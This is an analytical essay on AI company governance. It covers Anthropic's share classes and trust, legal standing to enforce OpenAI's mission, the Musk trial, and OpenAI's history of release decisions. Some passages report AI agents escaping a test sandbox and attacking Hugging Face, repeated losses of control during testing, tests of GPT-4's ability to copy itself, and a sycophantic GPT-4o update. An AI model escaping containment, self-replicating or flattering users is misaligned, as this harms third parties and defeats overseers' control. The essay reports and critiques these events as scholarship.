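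An override would need a formal vote, so it would probably come too late to save a launch that the board had blocked that week. It would matter more for the next dispute, because trustees who know that a united group of founders and employees can reduce their powers may hesitate to use those powers against a popular chief executive. OpenAI's employees quickly rallied behind theirs in 2023.

The founders would lose control only if at least five of the seven left. Anthropic begins to wind down the Class F share when fewer than three eligible founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, and takes the share back without paying for it after another 450 days. The founders' control would therefore last about a year and a half after the departures. It could last longer if, as The Straits Times reports, founders' successors count toward the minimum. Holders of Class A stock would then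 decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, and the employees' Class E shares would expire. KSL reports that the board would also become staggered, with only some directors facing election each year, which would slow a takeover by new shareholders.

The Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks this will happen well after the company expects AI to have transformed the world. If he is right, the releases that most worried the trust's designers will happen before the trust has its greatest power.

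### The case for keeping investors out

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the seven founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warned that the new structure, which it believes has no direct precedent among public companies, could make an unwanted merger or takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Nobody can buy control of Anthropic while the founders hold the Class F share and refuse to sell. This is the structure's main advantage for release decisions, because it removes the takeover threat that drives Hart and Zingales's amoral drift.

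Anthropic supported its case with examples of commercial restraint. It had limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and had chosen not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. These examples suggest that its leaders will sometimes forgo revenue, but Anthropic made both choices before the Class F share existed, when investors still elected a director. They are therefore evidence of the founders' judgment, but weak evidence on whether the founders needed a guaranteed majority to exercise it.

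Outside shareholders sometimes want a company to slow down. According to The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who tried to raise the issue at annual meetings. Those shareholders couldn't force a change because Mark Zuckerberg controlled the votes. Anthropic's structure would likewise protect its founders from investors who thought a model was too dangerous to sell.

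Competition also creates pressure, and no class of shares can remove it. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI, and it will not unilaterally slow the development of the most advanced models. Founders who believe that a careful company must stay at the front have a mission-based reason to launch quickly, even if no investor is pressing them. The trust's directors are supposed to test that reasoning, which they can do only if they are independent of the founders.

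Outsiders have had few ways to check that independence. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the trust can elect most of the board, and this exempts it from some governance rules. Financial Express reports that Anthropic expects to use an exemption that allows some members of its nominating and corporate governance committee not to be independent. The audit and compensation committees have only independent directors.

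The more important gap is that, as of October 7, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement to which the trust appeared to be a party. loops thought the voting agreement might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. If it gives the founders a say over the trust's candidates, the four directors who could delay a launch over the founders' objections may be people the founders helped select.

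## Who can enforce a duty to humanity

If OpenAI's directors ignored their safety committee, or Anthropic's founders quietly chose the trust's directors, almost nobody outside the two companies could sue them for breaking a promise to humanity. Most outsiders would lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Courts generally require plaintiffs to have suffered an injury of their own, and breaking a promise to humanity doesn't injure any particular person.

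There is also a practical reason the law lets only a few people enforce a duty to humanity. If anyone could sue on humanity's behalf, a patient waiting for a new drug could ask one judge to speed up a model's release while a virologist asked another to stop it, and a competitor could pay for either case. The main enforcer is a state official for a charity and the shareholders for a public benefit corporation (PBC).

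### A state official as humanity's representative

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice has said that in OpenAI's case the beneficiaries are "all of humanity", although only voters in Delaware, which has about a million people, elect the attorney general.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a similar role because OpenAI holds charitable assets there. State law makes his office primarily responsible for supervising such charities, even those incorporated elsewhere. A charity's directors and officers can also sue under California law, as can people with a contractual or property interest in its assets and anyone the attorney general authorizes. Everyone else has to ask the attorney general to act.

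Many people have asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to enforce OpenAI's duty to humanity. One coalition's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets and that the attorney general had a duty to step in. In May 2025, OpenAI responded to a petition against its restructuring by telling Bonta's office that it was complying fully with the law. After the recapitalization, the Economic Security Project publicized another coalition's call for Bonta to revisit his agreement with the company. The *OpenAI Report Card* graded OpenAI's compliance with that agreement, but the campaigners who produced it weren't parties to the agreement and had no evident way to enforce it.

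An attorney general also has other interests to consider. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The memorandum of understanding that Bonta's office signed in 2025 praises OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue and requires notice before the company moves its headquarters out of the state. A resident of another country could reasonably wonder whether Bonta would put humanity ahead of California's budget. But he sued OpenAI a year later, so the money has not made him unwilling to confront the company.

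The California Attorney General has some legal advantages over private plaintiffs. State law gives him ten years to enforce a charitable trust. Disputes under the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and he reserved all his other rights when he signed it. But the memorandum sets no penalty for breaking its terms, so he would have to persuade a judge to order a remedy.

### The threshold for shareholders

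Anthropic has never been a charity, so nobody can enforce a charitable duty against it. Its directors have only a PBC's duty to balance profit against other interests. The legal scholar Darryll Jones describes a PBC as, in effect, an agreement among investors to give up some unspecified amount of profit for the public good. In *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, he says he thinks it takes great faith in human character to expect this to work. His description helps explain who can enforce the duty, since outsiders are not parties to the agreement. Under Delaware law, a PBC's directors owe no duty to anyone merely because they have an interest in the public benefit.

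Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, even shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

The two thresholds are far apart for companies of this size. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in May 2026, 2% of the company was worth about $17 billion. As long as OpenAI Group stays private, only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other large investors could meet the threshold alone. Anthropic is listed, so $2 million of stock would be enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price of $83. A campaign group with that much to invest could qualify, though to sue on the company's behalf it would generally need to have owned shares when the directors made the challenged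 decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust probably could not qualify by itself, because it holds a single share with no financial value.

Winning would be difficult too. The law doesn't rank those interests, so a board that recorded its reasons for a launch could probably show that it had balanced them. Delaware doesn't treat a failure to balance as disloyalty or bad faith unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the company's charter provides otherwise. A company can therefore shield its directors from paying damages, which leaves a court order as the main remedy.

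Most shareholders also stand to profit from a launch, which makes them odd guardians of the public's interest. But an investor with shares in many companies might fear that one reckless launch could damage all of them.

### Musk's attempt at private enforcement

Elon Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose. He had given the nonprofit $38 million, and he argued that OpenAI held such gifts in trust for its original mission. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) included more than 20 counts, among them breach of charitable trust, antitrust violations, false advertising and racketeering. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers divided the case and held a trial on the charity claims first.

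Associated Press' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and wanted Altman removed from the board. Mondaq's *When Timing Controls The Outcome* reports that he alleged more than $150 billion in damages. He also claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust. None of the remedies he sought dealt directly with releases, though new leaders might have made different decisions about them.

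OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk was trying to help his own AI company, xAI. Both sides' accounts of his motives could be partly true. Few people can afford a case like this, and those who can may have a business reason to bring it. Limits on standing are meant to reduce this danger, among others.

After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on May 18, 2026, to find that Musk had sued too late. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), they never got past the first question on the verdict form. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

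Fortune (2026) describes the time limit as three years. Musk filed the case in August 2024. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives cut-off dates of August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. By August 2021, OpenAI had created its capped-profit partnership and taken Microsoft's first $1 billion.

The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether Microsoft had helped. It also did not decide whether Musk's efforts to hire away OpenAI's staff should have barred him from winning, a defense mentioned in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. A future court could still find that OpenAI owed an enforceable charitable duty and broke it.

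The ruling does show how time limits can protect a company that changes gradually. A donor who sues at the first small step can show little harm, but one who waits until the harm is obvious may have missed the deadline by years.

Musk promised to appeal, but a party usually can't appeal until the judge has resolved the whole case, and his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still pending. On May 19, he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which would let him appeal at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which follows the court record into August 2026, reports that the judge had not entered that judgment and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Headlines about an appeal by xAI concern a different case, over trade secrets.

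In July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a retired federal judge, to mediate. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* quotes her as seeking a "just, speedy and inexpensive resolution". The mediation is confidential and covers every claim without a final judgment. If Musk and OpenAI settle everything, the most prominent private attempt to enforce OpenAI's charitable duty may end without any court ruling on that duty.

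Even so, the trial put executives and directors under oath and made internal documents public, including Microsoft's memo about its profit cap and Kolter's account of the delays his committee requested. Those disclosures may help an attorney general, who has more time to sue than Musk had.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI was testing experimental models in a supposedly isolated environment. Hundreds of agents running on those models escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

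California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping, and realized it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

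Bonta makes two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California's business code prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

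He wants the court to order safer testing, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000. If it instead counted a misleading statement once for each of a million Californians, the defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

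OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state seemed to be singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that other AI companies have also disclosed that their agents broke out of tests. Those disclosures give some support to his first point, but they don't answer the allegation that OpenAI overlooked specific warning signs.

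Bonta's suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, but its caption cites only the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and news reports describe the same two claims. He could have brought both against a company with no mission. The introduction calls OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" and doesn't mention charity law or the memorandum.

The suit is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's structure makes it more accountable than its competitors. Bonta may have chosen the laws that were easiest to apply, because a judge can decide whether a safety claim was misleading without deciding what benefits humanity. The memorandum preserves both sides' rights in other litigation, so he could still sue under charity law.

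The attorney general is supposed to protect the Foundation's assets for the public, but his choice means he is asking for money from the Foundation itself. He also wants money from OpenAI Group, and the Foundation would bear about a quarter of that cost through its shares.

The dispute over information may matter more for future releases. Bonta's office meets regularly with OpenAI under the memorandum, but it still had to issue subpoenas. He says the company answered with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively and will keep sharing information. If an attorney general with subpoenas can't find out what happened in a test four months earlier, he is unlikely to learn about a dangerous result in the weeks before a launch.

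### A suit that ignores corporate structure

Four days before Bonta filed his case, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) names them as Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

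The advocacy groups also rely on the unfair competition law, but ask for much more than Bonta does. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that they want each company immediately banned from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. They argue that the companies' leaders have described the danger as catastrophic, and that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent it. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, notes that the groups also cite cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems.

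Under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges, so the nonprofits can't sue based only on a risk to all of humanity. HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms the companies threatened. This is a plausible basis for standing. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet the requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as it doesn't count the cost of the lawsuit.

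Google and Meta are defendants on the same terms as Anthropic and OpenAI, so success wouldn't depend on any company's charter or trust. The ban would be hard to win because a judge would have to decide that future models from five companies are too dangerous to build, and many judges would prefer to leave that decision to legislators. Private plaintiffs under this law also can't collect the civil penalties available to Bonta, so if the judge refuses the ban, the groups may gain little beyond publicity and perhaps some internal documents.

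### Stopping a launch in time

In the earlier example, OpenAI finds three weeks before a launch that its model helps novices grow a dangerous virus. Bonta's case would be strongest if the Safety and Security Committee had ordered a halt and executives were about to launch anyway. He could ask the San Francisco court to enforce the committee's authority under the memorandum, and the judge wouldn't have to assess the virus. If the committee had approved the launch, Bonta would have to prove that its members had ignored the mission, which is much harder. Either way, he would have to hear about the dispute before the launch, perhaps from an employee.

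Anthropic has no charity or comparable agreement to enforce. A state could use its general business laws, and a shareholder with $2 million in stock could allege that the board had failed to balance the public's interests. Either would need the confidential test results quickly. A donor's suit would be even slower. Musk waited about 20 months for a trial. According to filings listed by Law360, he asked in November 2024 for a preliminary injunction to restrain OpenAI while the case continued, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused it in March 2025.

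After a launch has caused harm, evidence is easier to find and more people have standing. Victims can sue over their own injuries without proving any duty to humanity. More than 30 plaintiffs or groups of plaintiffs have done so over a mass shooting in British Columbia in which they say ChatGPT played a part. States can seek penalties or make a company give up its profits, and the prospect of paying may make executives more careful before a launch.

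Harm from one model can also give a court grounds to restrict the next. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request is still pending. Eight other states later asked for limits on self-improving models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that after Florida's request, Pusateri said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The request may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face attack.

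This way of enforcing safety works only if an early harm is small enough to learn from. In a November filing that the nonprofits cite, Anthropic warned that the damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover. No penalty or refund could repair that damage, and a court could help only if someone with standing had brought a convincing case before the catastrophe.

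## OpenAI's release decisions under the profit cap

While the profit cap was in force, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had the power to stop a launch, but several former directors have said under oath that they often didn't know one was coming.

Much of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) describes thousands of pages that the court unsealed in January 2026, including parts of depositions (sworn pretrial testimony). In May, jurors watched recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and from the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, and the former safety employee Rosie Campbell testified in person. These witnesses were under oath, but they were recalling events from years earlier and mostly answering questions chosen to help Musk.

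### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It at first published only a model about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI announced the profit cap 25 days after GPT-2, so the cap can't easily explain the original release decision. Microsoft's executives had heard about the planned structure by November 2018, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes. But GPT-2 earned nothing, so a limit on returns gave nobody a reason to treat it differently. The signers of the GPT-2 announcement were researchers and policy staff, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three future founders of Anthropic. No public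 record shows that the board voted on the decision.

The later stages took place under the cap, and the last two followed Microsoft's first investment. OpenAI used the time to study misuse with four outside research groups. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University trained a copy of the full model with about $50,000 of computing, which made further delay less useful. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

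OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2 but gave it away after nine months. A conventional company might also have withheld the model, but in order to sell it, so the free release suggests that the staff's concern about misuse was sincere. OpenAI's motives were harder to distinguish with GPT-3 in 2020. It kept that model on its own servers and sold access, explaining that it could cut off abusive customers and that the income would pay for research.

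### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. A year later, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that executives had decided to release it only about two weeks before the launch, after hearing rumors that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic had one but was holding it back. OpenAI's leaders described ChatGPT to staff as a low-key research preview. The highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, but ChatGPT reached a million in five days.

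Zilis testified that she and the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" that something so big had happened without any communication with directors. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, add that this was the first concern about Altman she raised internally. She must have meant the outside directors, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors as well as senior staff and presumably knew.

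Toner has given slightly different accounts of how she learned of ChatGPT's launch. *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT* quotes her saying on a podcast in 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media* reports similar testimony at the trial. But Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a report that she first heard of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both accounts could be true if that director then passed on what was circulating online. In neither account did an executive tell her beforehand.

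OpenAI's lawyers had reasons to question Zilis's evidence. She used to work for Musk and has four children with him. When she recalled messages at trial that she had not remembered in her deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said sarcastically that her "long-lost memories" had been recovered. But McCauley also confirmed under oath that Altman had failed to inform the board before ChatGPT's release, so that part of Zilis's account doesn't depend on her credibility alone.

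OpenAI has mostly answered that the launch was not a major safety decision. Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the 2023 crisis, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that ChatGPT was a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable defense of the product's safety, and the betting pool suggests that staff expected a small launch, but it doesn't contradict the directors' claim that nobody told them. The chat format also made an existing model much easier to use and set off a race among AI companies, an effect that a board responsible for the mission might have wanted to consider.

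OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time, despite the cap on investors' returns. In the filing quoted by Heath, Musk's lawyers wrote that Microsoft had told Altman OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion. The two companies were negotiating that investment when ChatGPT came out. The filing is one side's case, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the negotiations influenced the launch. But the timing fits the earlier calculation that a cap does little to discourage an investor from wanting a product early.

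ChatGPT's release is the easiest case to judge, because the outside directors learned about it too late to delay it, restrict it or ask for more tests.

### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. Toner testified that the board saw a demonstration in the summer of 2022, so the directors knew about GPT-4 long before the public did, which was not the case with ChatGPT. Microsoft's leaders saw a demonstration at about the same time. A draft of a book by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was a trial exhibit and describes Altman showing the model at Bill Gates's home on August 24.

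OpenAI spent the intervening months testing and adjusting the model. It hired more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behavior, and the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. The center found early versions ineffective at this, but it did not have the final version and could not train the model further. The extra time seems to have been useful, since a person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times in 2025 that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work.

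According to the published evidence, OpenAI's staff and executives were responsible for this testing. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 that autumn, contacted a director because he was worried about the safety effort. He said the director had seen a demonstration of the model but had not tried it. Labenz later concluded that OpenAI had been doing much more safety work than he could see, and that it had probably released GPT-4 at the right time. His account is therefore stronger evidence about how closely that director followed the model than about whether the launch was a mistake.

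OpenAI also asked professional forecasters how launching GPT-4 might affect competition. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the model less would somewhat slow the race among AI companies. OpenAI published this prediction when it released the model, so it had considered the argument for delay before going ahead. It has not said whether the directors saw the forecast. A longer delay would have cost the company money and might have benefited everyone else, and the nonprofit's control was supposed to influence such choices.

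The directors appear to have received wrong information about a review at least once. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told them that the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. McCauley confirmed in her deposition that Altman's statement was among the incidents that led the board to lose trust in him. Directors who believed the reviewers had approved all three would have had no reason to step in.

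### Microsoft's test in India

Around the same time, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. The Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that an outside director learned of the test from an employee in a hallway, after a long board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. McCauley testified that Altman's failure to disclose it was another incident that concerned the board.

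Local News Matters (2026) reports that Toner also said Microsoft had released a version without approval, and that she was concerned that the board "did not know about it beforehand" when GPT-4 came out. She had seen GPT-4 months earlier, so she probably meant the unapproved version or ChatGPT rather than GPT-4 itself.

Campbell described this unreviewed release at the trial. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI, though TechCrunch notes that she called this a "speculative opinion". Her answer weakened Musk's position as a defender of safety but had no bearing on whether Microsoft had skipped the review.

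Microsoft's GPT-4 chatbot insulted and threatened some users after the company opened it to more people in February 2023. A user had complained on a Microsoft forum the previous November about similar behavior from a test version. A review by the Deployment Safety Board might have been useful, but nobody has shown that the board would have noticed the problem or delayed the test because of it.

The case also shows a limit of nonprofit control. The nonprofit's board could dismiss OpenAI's executives, but Microsoft decided to go ahead in India, and its managers answered to an ordinary board. OpenAI's mission could affect them only through the two companies' agreements. When Microsoft didn't follow the agreed process, the nonprofit's directors depended on OpenAI's executives to tell them.

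### GPT-4 Turbo

The most widely reported testimony about a release concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and more capable version of GPT-4 that Altman presented at a developer conference on November 6, 2023. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

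Murati checked with Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive and former general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's. She says she then had the model reviewed anyway. She took part in both conversations, so this is good evidence that Altman told her something she found to be wrong. It is weaker evidence that he lied, since he might have misunderstood Kwon. She told the court that her issue with Altman was "not about safety" but about the chaos he created, although Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that she also described him as deceptive at times.

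Sutskever described the same incident in a 52-page memo in 2023, which he wrote for three outside directors before they dismissed Altman. The section is headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Because the memo dates from the time, it doesn't rely on a witness's memory two years later, but its value still depends on how Sutskever knew what he wrote. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, recorded in October 2025, he said that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he never asked Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, or whether Altman had opposed a review. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but only "through secondhand knowledge".

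McCauley's testimony has the same weakness. She agreed that Altman had misrepresented the legal department's view and said the directors had seen screenshots to that effect. So the memo, McCauley's answer and Murati's deposition probably all depend on Murati and are not independent evidence. Kwon's own account would be much better corroboration.

Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without the Deployment Safety Board's review, and that Altman had told the directors it didn't need one. Murati's testimony conflicts with this. She was in charge of the technical staff and says she arranged the review herself, so she was in a better position to know than Toner. Both accounts could be right if the review took place after the launch or covered only part of the model.

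Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, could not settle this disagreement because he had no knowledge of what had happened. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely told others that it needed none. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

Altman's testimony did little to resolve the matter. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) says that when they asked him about accusations of dishonesty, he mostly asked them to point to specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations. In 2024, OpenAI's Taylor said an independent review had found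 that the directors did not dismiss Altman over product safety or the pace of development (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). That finding concerns the directors' motives, so Altman could still have misinformed Murati about a review.

If Murati's account is right, GPT-4 Turbo went through a review because one executive did not accept what another had told her. The directors appear to have learned of the dispute from screenshots. There is no public sign that the review changed the model or its launch date.

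### GPT-4o

OpenAI had a different board by the time it launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and a written policy let that board reverse a launch. The model could hold a spoken conversation with almost no delay. OpenAI presented it the day before Google's annual developer conference.

Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the team that tested for catastrophic risks had compressed its work into one week to meet the launch date. Some employees said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one told the newspaper. A member of the testing team said the tests had been sufficient but had not been done in the best way. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

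The Wall Street Journal later reported that the testers had worked 20-hour days without time to check their results. Its sources said a further analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs. OpenAI's safety report, published in August, rated the model's written persuasion as a borderline "medium" risk. OpenAI's policy allowed the release of any model rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

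A longer test might therefore have produced a more accurate rating without stopping the launch. The compressed schedule still mattered because the staff did not know the rating would be medium. If they had found a high risk on the last day, executives would have had to cancel an event they had already planned.

No public evidence shows what OpenAI's directors knew about the schedule. Under the policy, they should have received the test reports when executives did, but a report completed just before a launch leaves part-time directors little time to read it. The board created its Safety and Security Committee 15 days after the launch.

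OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because its automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it, and began withdrawing it three days later. In its explanation, OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It described the work of testers and product staff but mentioned no involvement by directors, although the Safety and Security Committee could by then delay major launches. A routine update may not have seemed important enough to bring to the committee.

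### The open-weight model of 2025

OpenAI's clearest public delay under the profit cap came near the end of that period, when it was preparing to release an open-weight language model, which anybody could download, run and alter. It was the company's first since GPT-2. In June 2025, Altman postponed the release until later in the summer, saying that researchers had achieved something unexpected. On July 11, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again to allow more safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the model back after publishing it.

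OpenAI's staff then tested what a malicious user might do by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The trained model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and performed worse than a model that OpenAI already offered through its own servers. Outside experts commented on the method, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. OpenAI released the model in two sizes on August 5, about three weeks later than planned.

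Altman's explanation is convincing, because the tests addressed a risk specific to downloadable models, but OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to delay. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a strong open-weight model on the day of the second postponement, so OpenAI may have welcomed more time to improve its own. OpenAI also lost little revenue by waiting, since it was giving the model away.

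Altman announced the delay of the open-weight model, and nobody has said publicly whether a director asked for it. Kolter says his committee formally requested two delays, but he did not name the models, so this could be one of them. If so, it would be the first known case in which a body of the nonprofit changed a release. If Altman and his staff decided on their own, the delay resembles GPT-2's, since in both cases employees held back a model that would have earned nothing directly.

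### Who held models back

OpenAI showed caution in these years, mostly through its staff and executives. Researchers staged the release of GPT-2, and employees and contractors tested GPT-4 for months. Murati sent GPT-4 Turbo for review, and Altman announced the delay of the open-weight model. No public record shows the nonprofit's board voting to delay, restrict or withhold any named model between 2019 and October 2025. Kolter's testimony is the main reason not to conclude that directors never did.

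The outside directors failed to act for different reasons. They did not know about ChatGPT or the test in India until afterward. They knew about GPT-4, and apparently let executives decide when to release it. For the three enhancements, they relied on approvals that, according to Toner, mostly did not exist. A board with no financial interest in a launch is a weak safeguard if the people who want the launch control the information it receives.

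In an October 2015 email to Musk, Altman suggested a small safety board that would hold the "second key" for releasing OpenAI's work, meaning nothing could be released until the board agreed. OpenAI's directors had the weaker power to interrupt executives, who could launch without their approval.

The structure may still have influenced releases through the people it attracted. Campbell testified that OpenAI's mission drew her to the company, and the researchers who insisted on caution with GPT-2 had joined OpenAI while it was a charity. A conventional company might have hired fewer such people or listened to them less. But this effect is hard to separate from the founders' own views, and it weakened when cautious employees left, as Campbell did after OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024.

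The Deployment Safety Board is also weak evidence for the structure. OpenAI shared it with Microsoft, which agreed to reviews despite having ordinary shareholders. Toner said its procedures became "less slapdash" while she was a director, though she still worried about its "fragility". Such improvements could come from executives' desire to avoid scandals as easily as from a duty to humanity.

### What the lawsuit may have left out

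Musk's lawyers needed to show that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the mission, so they had reason to present launches that went wrong rather than routine reviews. Suppose 20 releases required review by the Deployment Safety Board and OpenAI bypassed it for two. Jurors would hear at length about those two and perhaps nothing about the other 18. An outsider reading the testimony couldn't tell whether OpenAI bypassed the board rarely or most of the time.

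Selection can also hide failures. Toner and McCauley could testify only about incidents they had learned about, often by accident. If an employee had not mentioned the test in India to a director, it might not have come up. The central events of the case took place in 2023 or earlier, so the trial produced much less evidence about GPT-4o and the open-weight model. Accounts of both still rely on unnamed employees and OpenAI's own statements.

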